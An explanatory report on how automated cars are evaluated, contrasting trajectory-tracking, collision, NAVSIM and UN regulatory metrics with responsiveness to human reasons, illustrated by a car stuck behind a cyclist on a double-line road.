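# Evaluating automated vehicle behaviour against human reasons, beyond trajectory tracking

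## How an automated car chooses a manoeuvre, and what a human reason is

An automated vehicle uses hardware and software to do some or all of the driving, which includes observing the road, deciding where to go next, and steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers have well-established ways to measure how closely such a vehicle follows the path its software has planned. Whether the planned manoeuvre was justified, given what the passengers, other road users and traffic authorities had reason to want, is a separate question, which researchers have only recently tried to answer with numbers. Many of these attempts come from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where engineers, philosophers and psychologists have worked from the principle of meaningful human control. This principle requires that an automated system respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and that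 some person be answerable for what the system does.

### From the sensors to the steering

Conventional driving software works in stages. Perception software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist ahead, a double line to the left and nothing coming the other way. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each position. The controller works out how hard to accelerate or brake, and how far to turn the wheels, to follow that trajectory.

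Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, describe one planner and controller in enough detail to follow a decision through. Their planner starts from the car's present state and strings together short, pre-computed pieces of motion. A search algorithm called A* looks for the cheapest chain of pieces that reaches the goal, where the cost of a chain is

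$$J_{\text{path}} = w_1 J_{\text{length}} + w_2 J_{\text{smoothness}} + w_3 J_{\text{obstacle clearance}} + w_4 J_{\text{traffic rule}}$$

The four $J$ terms penalise long paths, uneven paths, passing too near an obstacle, and entering an area that the traffic rules forbid. The designers choose the weight $w$ on each term. In normal operation they make $w_4$ so large that the search treats a forbidden lane much like a solid object and produces no path through it, even when the lane is empty. None of the four terms measures delay, so a passenger's running late has no influence on which path the search selects.

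The planner sends the controller a reference trajectory, but not the penalties and weights behind it. At every time step, the controller predicts the car's position, heading and speed a short way ahead, and picks the acceleration and steering angle that keep the predicted motion close to the reference without abrupt inputs. It also slows the car when a collision threatens. But its cost function rewards a move into the other lane only if the reference trajectory already goes there.

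In engineering, tracking means how closely the driven path follows the reference trajectory, and the tracking error is the remaining difference in position, heading or speed. A controller can keep that error very small whatever the planner has chosen.

Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, replace the separate stages with a learned network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and braking. Such a system may contain no traffic-rule weight that an engineer could read directly, but people can still ask whether the manoeuvre it produces is justified.

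### The cyclist and the double line

Much of this research uses a case that Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, adapted from footage of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driver-assistance software. The car came up behind a slow cyclist on a road whose double solid yellow lines forbid overtaking, and stayed there. The paper gives two accounts of a human crossing the lines. In one, a driver ahead of the Tesla overtook illegally; in the other, a human driver "intervenes and overtakes".

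In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving about what the car should do in a fuller version of the scenario. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting at the office and will arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its present speed. The cyclist is travelling at half that speed. No permitted passing place is in sight, and the opposite lane is currently empty.

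Staying behind the cyclist doubles the travel time, so six minutes of following would make the passenger only three minutes late. The reason not to overtake is the road marking, which the road authority put there for safety. It is less clear which choice is better for the cyclist, because a car that passes too close is dangerous and one that stays close behind for a long time is unpleasant. Most drivers would resolve this ordinary situation in seconds without being able to say precisely how.

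The filmed car's restraint was observed on only one drive, with one version of the software. In a 2025 investigation notice, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, listed 18 complaints, two media reports and two incident reports about Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged. The allegations include entering opposing lanes around a turn and crossing double yellow lines.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arms-control debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Critics doubted that these weapons could tell a combatant from a civilian, and some held that no machine should decide over life and death. They also feared a "responsibility gap", in which a weapon does something terrible and nobody can fairly be held responsible. By November 2015, nine states had called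 for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Many more people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over the use of force, but neither policymakers nor designers had a detailed theory of what that meant.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their theory, a person is responsible for an act when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise that a stranger's need for help is a reason to go out into the street, and still be unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the test to the whole arrangement of people, software and machinery through which someone acts.

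The resulting tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and doesn't refer to following a path. In Nozick's theory, a person knows something only if the belief would have been different had the facts been different, just as a thermometer's reading would be lower in a colder room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the point with an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

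The same doubt applies to the car behind the cyclist. An observer may approve of its waiting without knowing whether the double line affected its decision. Suppose the road authority replaces the double line with a broken one and nothing else changes. If the car now passes, the marking made a difference. If it still waits, its lawful behaviour on the first road may have come from something else, such as a heavy penalty on every lane change. A car is reason-responsive if its decisions change in the right direction when the relevant reasons change, so establishing this takes comparisons like this one rather than a single well-behaved drive.

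Both senses of "tracking" appear in the same papers. In their supervision study, Suryana and colleagues report a simulated car "effectively tracking the planned trajectory" while its alignment with human reasons got worse. This report uses "trajectory tracking" only for closeness to a path, and "the tracking condition" for responsiveness to reasons. A car can do well on one and badly on the other. One that wanders a little within its lane but gives the cyclist room when needed may well drive better than one that follows its path more closely but doesn't give that room.

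"Control" also has an unusual meaning here. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, call meaningful human control a control philosophy rather than an operational control theory, because it can hold when nobody is steering. Classical control engineering studies the causal link between a controller and a machine. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, instead consider how far the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals, so a legislator who has never seen the car can count as one of the people controlling it.

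A system can meet the tracking condition and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons. The condition also does not specify whose reasons count. In their short discussion of cars, they expect a system to be able to follow all traffic rules at all times and some unwritten conventions sometimes. Taken literally, this favours the Tesla that waited. The later Delft studies of the cyclist case are more permissive and treat the rule as one weighty reason among several.

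The other half of meaningful human control, the tracing condition, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe how this can fail in a partly automated car. The manufacturer knows the limits of the technology but shifts responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions, while the driver accepts the responsibility and overrates the car. This failure can occur whatever the car does behind the cyclist. The tracking condition is the main basis for judging the manoeuvre itself, and existing evaluation methods deal mostly with that condition.

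### From distant values to immediate intentions

A car's behaviour usually has many reasons behind it at once. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a car that steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, go home, get to bed early and, by being rested, do well in her job.

They order such reasons on a scale that starts from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategic planning (where to go and by what route), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). They extend the scale beyond the individual driver to a society's norms and values. The most immediate reasons are simple intentions close in time to the behaviour, such as the intention to brake. Plans are more distant, and laws and values more distant still. These distant reasons are more complex and shape behaviour only through more immediate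 ones. Only the relative order matters, so a vehicle on Mars that responds to a steering command from Earth about 14 minutes late is still responding to an immediate reason. Drivers' reasons tend to be towards the immediate end of the scale, and governments' reasons towards the distant end.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car, on Autopilot, drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car was responsive to the driver's immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it could not serve his more distant reason, to arrive alive, once he had stopped paying attention. It could not detect that he was unable to step in, so it did not slow down and pull over. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control, provided the added automation responds to the more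 distant reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a policy with two rules. The system responds to an immediate reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one, and it responds to the most immediate of the reasons that remain. In the cyclist case, the passenger's wish to overtake conflicts with a traffic law, which is a more distant reason, so the car waits. They offer the policy only as an example, and note that a designer who valued individual freedom more could give priority to some immediate reasons instead.

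Later studies sort reasons into four levels, adding a moral level to Michon's three. The definitions below come from the interview study by Suryana and colleagues, and the right-hand column applies them to the cyclist.

| Level | What it covers | A reason in the cyclist case |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Ethical principles, social norms and the law | The double line forbids crossing; the cyclist must not come to harm |
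| Strategic | Longer-term goals for the journey | The meeting starts in 20 minutes |
| Tactical | Manoeuvres among other road users | The opposite lane is clear now and may not stay so |
| Operational | Moment-to-moment steering and braking | Hard braking would jolt the passenger |

The levels help sort reasons, and one statement can belong to several. The "moral" level is broader than the word suggests in ordinary speech, since it includes traffic law as well as fairness and the avoidance of harm. The two-rule policy therefore cannot settle some conflicts. If the marking requires the car to wait, but a wide and early pass would be better for the cyclist's wellbeing, both reasons are at the same level and distance cannot decide between them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues more generally that the reasons in a situation sometimes do not determine what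 should be done, which creates problems for both the tracking condition and the tracing condition.

### Reasons that justify and motives that explain

In everyday speech, "reason" can mean either whatever moved someone to act or a consideration that counts in favour of the act. Suppose the passenger is desperate to overtake because they believe the meeting is at nine, not knowing that a colleague has moved it to ten. That belief explains the passenger's impatience but does not justify crossing the line. Conversely, broken glass at the edge of the road, which may force the cyclist to swerve, is a reason to leave a wide gap even if nobody in the car has noticed it.

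The interview study explicitly uses "reason" in the justifying sense, which the tracking condition needs. Otherwise a car that moved into the opposite lane whenever an irritable passenger wanted it to would count as highly responsive to reasons. The literature does not use this sense consistently, though. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly of intentions and plans, which are closer to motives. Even the interviews mix the two senses, since one question asked the experts why the people in the video would act as they did, and they could answer with an explanation at least as readily as with a justification.

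The same confusion between a reason and a state of mind can affect measurement. In the supervision study, Suryana and colleagues represent the driver's interest in efficiency as perceived impatience, which grows with the time spent close behind the cyclist. Lost time can justify overtaking, but impatience is a state of mind and need not be proportional to the time lost. An evaluator who asks passengers how they felt may therefore judge the same drive differently from one who calculates how late they would have been.

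## How planners and controllers are normally assessed

Engineers normally test an automated car piece by piece. They measure how well the controller follows its path, how close the car comes to hitting anything, and how much the planner's choices differ from a human driver's. Public benchmarks combine several of these measurements into one score, which researchers use to rank driving systems.

### How closely the car follows its path

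Engineers split the tracking error in position into two parts, measured at each moment. The sideways error $e^{\perp}$ runs across the intended direction of travel, and the lengthwise error $e^{\parallel}$ runs along it. If the reference position is $(x_r, y_r)$ with heading $\theta_r$, and the car is at $(x, y)$, then

$$e^{\parallel} = (x-x_r)\cos\theta_r + (y-y_r)\sin\theta_r$$

$$e^{\perp} = -(x-x_r)\sin\theta_r + (y-y_r)\cos\theta_r$$

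The heading error is the angle between the car's actual and intended directions, and the speed error is the corresponding difference in speed.

Engineers summarise the error over a whole drive as an average, a root mean square (which gives large errors more influence) or a maximum. A car that is 5 cm off its path for 99 seconds and 1 m off for one second has an average sideways error of about 6 cm, a root mean square of 11 cm and a maximum of 1 m. The average is close to useless if the 1 m error happens while the car is beside a cyclist.

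Many controllers also use these errors to decide how to drive. The one in the supervision study by Suryana and colleagues, which looks a short way ahead at every time step, is an example of model predictive control. It finds the sequence of accelerations and steering angles with the lowest total cost, carries out only the first of them, and then starts again from the car's new position. The cost is

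$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\left(\|e_t^{\perp}\|^2_{Q_\perp} + \|e_t^{\parallel}\|^2_{Q_\parallel} + \|e_{\theta v,t}\|^2_{Q_{\theta v}} + \|u_t\|^2_{R} + \|\Delta u_t\|^2_{R_d}\right) + \|x_N - x_{\text{ref},N}\|^2_{Q_f}$$

Here $N$ is the number of time steps, $e_{\theta v,t}$ contains the heading and speed errors, $u_t$ contains the acceleration and steering angle, and $\Delta u_t$ is their change from one step to the next. Each term is a squared quantity multiplied by the weight shown in its subscript. The last term penalises deviation from the reference at the end of the stretch.

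Suppose the car should be 20 m along a straight lane, in the middle, at 5 m/s. It is actually at 19.7 m, 10 cm too far left, pointing 0.02 radians (about one degree) off course and moving at 5.2 m/s. With illustrative weights of 10 on the sideways and heading errors and 1 on the other two, the tracking part of the cost for this step is

$$10(0.1)^2 + 1(0.3)^2 + 10(0.02)^2 + 1(0.2)^2 = 0.234$$

Braking at 0.5 m/s², with a weight of 0.1 on acceleration, adds 0.025 and brings the total to 0.259.

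The cost would be the same if the planner had sent the car across the double line and the car had followed that path with the same errors. The cost function also penalises leaving the path even when there is a good reason to. If the planned pass left the cyclist too little room, moving one metre further away would add $10 \times 1^2 = 10$ to the cost, nearly forty times the total above.

Accurate tracking still matters. If the planner allows a cyclist 1.5 m of room but the controller lets the vehicle drift a metre towards them, only 0.5 m is left. A small tracking error is evidence that the steering, brakes and control software can carry out a plan at the speeds and on the surfaces tested.

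### Collisions and near misses

The collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of tests or the distance driven. Its main weakness is statistical uncertainty, because collisions are rare. If a car completes 1,000 independent tests without a collision, its true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A near miss also counts as a success, just like a pass with two metres to spare.

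Time-to-collision captures some of those near misses. For a car closing on a road user directly ahead,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{speed of the car} - \text{speed of the road user ahead}}$$

A car moving at 10 m/s, 8 m behind a cyclist moving at 5 m/s, has a time-to-collision of 1.6 seconds. Evaluators usually report the smallest value during the drive.

Situations with the same time to collision can differ in danger. A car closing at 15 m/s across a gap of 24 m also has 1.6 seconds left. The steady deceleration needed to avoid contact is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, which is 4.7 m/s² for this car but only 1.6 m/s² for the car behind the cyclist.

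The measure also misses close following. Once the car matches the cyclist's speed, the gap stops shrinking and the time-to-collision becomes infinite, even if the gap is only 2 m. The car could stay there for six minutes, increasingly alarming the cyclist, without lowering the minimum time-to-collision. To detect this, an evaluator needs the gap itself or the time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's speed (0.4 seconds here).

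Peak braking and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) indicate discomfort and can reveal that the car detected a hazard late. But an emergency stop for a child can be the right response, and a car that passes very close to a cyclist at a constant speed will score well on both measures.

### The competent and careful driver

None of these numbers has an obvious pass mark. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets one for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways without constant supervision. It compares the car with a model of a human driver. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision, and the regulation treats a collision as preventable if a "competent and careful" driver would have avoided it.

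In the case of another vehicle cutting in from the next lane, the model driver goes through these steps:

| Step | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in | When the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m off the centre of its lane |
| Judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 s later |
| Reaches full braking | 0.6 s later, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity (7.6 m/s²) |

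Suppose the car is travelling 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) faster than the vehicle cutting in. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the model driver touches the brake, 2.9 m while the braking builds up, and 0.7 m at full braking. The model driver can therefore just avoid a collision if the gap is about 10 m when they notice the vehicle. By this standard, a system fails if it hits a vehicle that cuts in at 12 m, but not if the vehicle cuts in at 8 m.

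A later version of the regulation added a second model, in which the driver begins to brake gently as danger builds rather than waiting and then braking fully. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

Both models provide a clear, repeatable test, but only for braking in a few kinds of motorway conflict. The regulation applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, so the models don't cover whether to overtake a slow cyclist on a two-way road.

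The newer UN rules cover fully driverless vehicles and set the standard differently. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Authorities approve vehicles under Regulation 185.

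Under the UN rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers must show through audited safety management, credible testing and structured evidence that their system poses "no unreasonable risk", and must monitor it once it is on the road, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The testing combines simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the January draft of the rules relies on a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, and does not prescribe a single performance metric. In the German trade magazine Autohaus, the headline of *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* sums up the standard as at least as safe as a human, and the article's summary describes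 the demands on driving skill as modest.

A safety case can include evidence that a reaction-time formula would not, such as how the car behaves around a cyclist it cannot lawfully pass. But the test of unreasonable risk considers only harm. A car that waits behind the cyclist at a safe distance for the whole journey poses very little risk, so a manufacturer could meet this standard without asking whether the wait was sensible.

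### Distance from a recorded human drive

To judge the planner's choice of path, researchers have traditionally compared it with what a human driver did in the same place. If $p_t$ is the planned position at time step $t$ and $p_t^{*}$ is the recorded human position, the average and final displacement errors over $T$ steps are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t - p_t^{*}\|, \qquad \text{FDE} = \|p_T - p_T^{*}\|$$

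These measures reward imitation of one driver on one occasion. Suppose the recorded driver passed the cyclist at a steady 10 m/s, leaving 1.5 m of room. A plan that follows the same path but 1.5 m closer to the cyclist hits them, with an average error of 1.5 m. Another plan stays behind the cyclist at 5 m/s. After one, two, three and four seconds it is 5, 10, 15 and 20 m behind the recorded car, so its average error is at least 12.5 m, about eight times that of the plan that hits the cyclist.

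A system can also score well without any view of the road. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, involve simple straight driving. A small neural network that received only the car's own motion, and no camera images, matched the best displacement errors on that dataset.

Comparing a plan with a recording is an open-loop test, because the car's choices have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the first part of the plan and moves the other road users, and the planner then makes a new plan from wherever the car has ended up. Small mistakes can therefore accumulate. A car that drifts 20 cm towards the cyclist is now in a position that the human driver never occupied, and it may plan less well from there.

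Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank systems very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published displacement errors for seven systems with their closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. UniAD had the smallest displacement error but the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures in its table give −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compares 83 planners in another simulator and also finds almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop performance.

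Closed-loop scores have their own built-in judgements. Bench2Drive calculates its driving score over $n$ routes as

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_j p_j^{(i)}$$

where $\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and each $p_j^{(i)}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50. Under one of the benchmark's two protocols, each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two such instances leave $0.70 \times 0.70 = 0.49$, so a car held up twice behind a cyclist could score slightly less than a car that ran someone over. The other protocol reports slow driving separately and allows more time, which raised one system's score from 65.89 to 73.86.

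CARLA, the simulator on which Bench2Drive runs, has a public leaderboard with a similar rule. It compares the car's speed with that of nearby vehicles and penalises a car that fails to keep up (*Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*).

### The NAVSIM driving scores

NAVSIM tries to keep the convenience of recordings while scoring what would happen if the car followed its plan. The system receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then drives that trajectory while every other road user repeats its recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

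$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The extended version that Cao and colleagues published in 2025, the EPDMS, adds traffic-rule and comfort checks:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \widetilde{\text{NC}} \times \widetilde{\text{DAC}} \times \widetilde{\text{DDC}} \times \widetilde{\text{TLC}} \times \frac{5\,\widetilde{\text{TTC}} + 5\,\widetilde{\text{EP}} + 2\,\widetilde{\text{LK}} + 2\,\widetilde{\text{HC}} + 2\,\widetilde{\text{EC}}}{16}$$

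Each subscore lies between 0 and 1. If any subscore outside the fraction is zero, the whole score is zero.

| Subscore | What it checks | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | Gate | Gate |
| DAC | Every corner of the car stays on the drivable area | Gate | Gate |
| DDC | Distance driven against oncoming traffic within any one second: 1 below 2 m, 0.5 from 2 m to 6 m, 0 from 6 m | Absent | Gate |
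| TLC | The car does not enter a junction on red | Absent | Gate |
| EP | Progress compared with a reference planner | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | Time-to-collision stays above a limit | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| C | Acceleration and jerk stay within limits | Weight 2 | Replaced by HC |
| LK | The car is not more than 0.5 m from a lane centre for over 2 s | Absent | Weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, including the join with the preceding 1.5 s of human driving | Absent | Weight 2 |
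| EC | Successive plans do not differ abruptly | Absent | Weight 2 |

The limits are generous. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) sets the time-to-collision limit at 0.9 seconds. *iPad* (2025), which describes a driving system trained on these scores, gives it as one second. The car that approached the cyclist with 1.6 seconds to spare passes under both limits. *iPad* also lists a comfort limit of 4.89 m/s² for sideways acceleration, about half the acceleration of gravity. Nearly every system in the original NAVSIM tests had a perfect comfort score, so that subscore did little to distinguish them.

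Scoring also considers fault, so a collision usually doesn't count against the car if another vehicle runs into the back of it. Dauner and colleagues adopted this rule because the replayed vehicles cannot react to the car, but it also lets a system brake sharply for no reason, cause a rear-end crash, and keep its collision score.

The tildes in the second formula mark a waiver. For each subscore $m$,

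$$\tilde{m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the recorded human driver scored 0 on } m \\ m(\text{car}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The car loses no points for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it outright in the same scene. In their supplement, Cao and colleagues give the example of a traffic light hidden by a lorry. The dataset labelled the light red when it was green, so without this waiver every car that correctly drove on would have scored zero. They also want to excuse sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. They acknowledge that the waiver may hide real failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

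The extended benchmark also tests whether a system can recover from small deviations. It scores the plan for the original scene ($s_1$), and then scores new plans from a set of computer-generated scenes in which the car starts in slightly different places four seconds later ($s_2^i$). The final score is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}_i\, s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - \hat{x}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

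where $\hat{x}$ is the place the car reached in the first stage, $x_i$ is the starting point of generated scene $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. A starting point 0.5 m from $\hat{x}$ has 29% of the weight of one exactly there, and a starting point 1 m away has less than 1%. In this version, simulated vehicles do react to the car. Cyclists and pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements, so a simulated cyclist can't wobble or pull over when a car comes too close.

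### Scoring the wait behind the cyclist

Suppose the car could drive at 10 m/s and the cyclist is moving at 5 m/s. A car that follows at a steady distance hits nothing, stays on the road, keeps a safe time-to-collision and rides smoothly, so NC, DAC, TTC and C are all 1. The PDMS then depends only on progress:

$$\text{PDMS} = \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5 + 2}{12} = \frac{7 + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

The car following the cyclist covers 20 m in four seconds. EP is that distance divided by the distance a reference planner, PDM-Closed, could safely cover. If the reference planner gets past the cyclist and covers 40 m, EP is 0.5 and the PDMS is 0.79. Even a car that made no progress would score 0.58 if the other subscores stayed at 1.

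However, PDM-Closed may not get past the cyclist either. By default it considers five target speeds but only three positions across the lane, the centre and one metre to either side, which may not give enough clearance on a narrow road. If it also got stuck, it would cover the same 20 m as the waiting car, so EP would be 1 and the waiting car would get a perfect score despite the delay.

The table compares waiting with a clean overtake across the double line, assuming full marks on everything else and counting only the first stage of the extended score.

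| Manoeuvre | PDMS | EPDMS, recorded driver waited | EPDMS, recorded driver overtook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits; reference planner also stuck | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Waits; reference planner gets past | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Overtakes across the double line | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The original score does not depend on lane direction, so the illegal overtake gets full marks. In the extended score, a car travelling at 10 m/s in the opposite lane covers more than 6 m within a second, so both driving direction compliance (DDC) and the total are 0. But if the recorded driver also spent long enough in that lane to score 0, the waiver restores full marks.

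The same overtake, with the same cyclist, markings and empty lane, can therefore score 0 or 1 depending on what the recorded driver did. A driver who crossed only briefly, and so scored 0.5, would not trigger the waiver. The direction check also measures only distance in the oncoming lane, so replacing the double line with a broken one would not change the score, even though it would make the overtake lawful.

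The benchmark also does not account for how long a situation lasts. Each test covers four seconds, so the benchmark would score the last four seconds of a six-minute wait exactly like the first four, and the score cannot reflect the passenger's increasing lateness or the cyclist's increasing discomfort.

### Where leading systems stand

On the original NAVSIM test, the recorded human drivers scored 94.8 out of 100. The best system in the 2024 paper, Hydra-MDP, scored 91.3 and was the winner of that year's NAVSIM competition. By January 2026, DrivoR, described in *Driving on Registers* (2026), had reached 94.6.

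DrivoR and the human drivers have almost equal total scores, but they lose points on different measures. The humans lose theirs almost entirely on progress, where they average 87.5 and DrivoR averages 91.6. DrivoR does slightly worse than the humans on collisions and staying on the road. However, the benchmark's designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, partly to get rid of labelling errors. Any at-fault collision, departure from the road or time-to-collision failure would have put the human below 80, so the human record on all three is perfect by construction.

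*S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating a system's total from its average subscores. For DrivoR, putting the averages into the formula gives 93.6 instead of 94.6. The totals differ because the benchmark scores each scene before averaging, and failures tend to occur together. A car that hits something, for example, has usually failed the time-to-collision check as well.

Scores on the harder two-stage test are much lower. In March 2026 PDM-Closed led the official leaderboard with 56.6, followed by DrivoR with 54.5. PDM-Closed has the advantage of exact information about the road and everyone on it, while DrivoR works from camera images. Some of the drop comes from multiplying the two stage scores, since a system that scores 75 in each stage ends up with 56. Caution also seems to raise the overall score. DrivoR's progress score was about 75 in both stages, while LTFv6 made more progress,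 at 84 and 90, but scored only 31.9 overall.

Some papers report extended scores of around 90, but they use the older, easier scenes and omit the second stage, which Cao and colleagues discourage. Two scores with the same name may also not be comparable, because the human-driver waiver has been corrected. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results from before and after that correction.

NAVSIM predicts closed-loop results better than displacement error does. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the PDMS and the Bench2Drive driving score. Cao and colleagues found that the extended score from the two-stage test accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores among their 83 planners, compared with 70% for the single-stage version. Both studies compare one simulation with another, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts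 performance on real roads.

SafeDrive is one exception even among the eight. It had the best collision score and ranked third on NAVSIM, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to penalties for slow driving. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the protocol behind these results excludes slow driving from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the systems that beat it in closed loop. SparseDriveV2, the closed-loop leader among the eight, had a driving score of 89.15 and completed 70% of its routes without an infraction.

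### What a good result supports

An evaluator can draw a definite conclusion from each of these measures, as long as it stays close to what the test examined. None of the measures uses the passenger's meeting, the cyclist's unease or the purpose of the double line as an input.

| A good result on | Entitles an evaluator to conclude that |
|---|---|
| Tracking error | The car can carry out the path it receives, in conditions like those tested |
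| Collision rate | Collisions are rarer than a limit that depends on the number of tests |
| Minimum time-to-collision | The car did not close quickly on anything at short range |
| Braking and jerk | The ride was smooth, and the car seldom had to react late |
| UN Regulation 157 driver models | The car avoids the motorway collisions that the model driver would avoid |
| Displacement error | The plan resembles what one person did on one occasion |
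| Closed-loop driving score | The car can finish simulated routes with few of the listed infractions |
| PDMS or EPDMS | Over a few seconds, the plan avoids the listed faults and keeps up reasonably well with a reference planner |

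## A car that follows its path well and still fails the people around it

In their supervision study, Suryana and colleagues simulated the same car behind the same cyclist twice. Both times the car stayed within centimetres of its planned path. In one run it followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. In the other it crossed into the opposite lane, overtook and arrived after 18 seconds. An engineer could not tell the runs apart from the tracking errors alone, but the passenger, the cyclist and the road authority would all have noticed the difference.

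### The simulated road

The car drives in the right-hand lane of a narrow two-way road, using the A* planner and the predictive controller described earlier. It can't pass the cyclist safely without entering the left lane, which the traffic rules forbid. In the companion study by Suryana and colleagues, which takes up the scene when the car reconsiders its path, the road is 7 m wide with a speed limit of 30 km/h, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, and there is no oncoming traffic.

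The software calculates a reason score for each of three stakeholders at every time step. Each score starts at 1 and has an acceptance threshold of 0.7.

| Stakeholder | Reason | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Road policymaker | Compliance with the lane rule | Crossing the centre line, and more so the further the car goes over it |
| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | Having the car within 8 m, and more so after a total of 5 s at that distance |
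| Driver | Efficient travel | A total of more than 10 s within 12 m of the cyclist |

The "driver" is the person travelling in the car, since the software does the driving.

### Thirty-five seconds behind the cyclist

In the waiting run, the car uses only the planner and controller. It repeatedly catches up with the cyclist, brakes, lets the gap open and speeds up again until it reaches the goal.

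*Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (Rahmani, Calvert and van Arem, 2025) describes the planning and control design behind the simulation, which probably explains this stopping and starting. To check for collisions, the software assumes that other road users will keep their present speed and steering, and that the car itself will accelerate to its desired speed. Behind a cyclist at 5 km/h, the software soon predicts a collision and plans a stop, because it has no separate option to match the cyclist's speed. Once the gap has grown enough, it no longer predicts a collision and the car sets off again. Rahmani and colleagues call this way of avoiding collisions conservative.

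The policymaker's score stays at 1 because the car never leaves its lane. The driver's score begins to fall after about 10 seconds and is close to zero by the end. The cyclist's score goes up and down with the gap but trends downwards. It can recover when the car drops back beyond 8 m, but the running total of time spent close behind never resets, so later approaches lower the score more than earlier ones.

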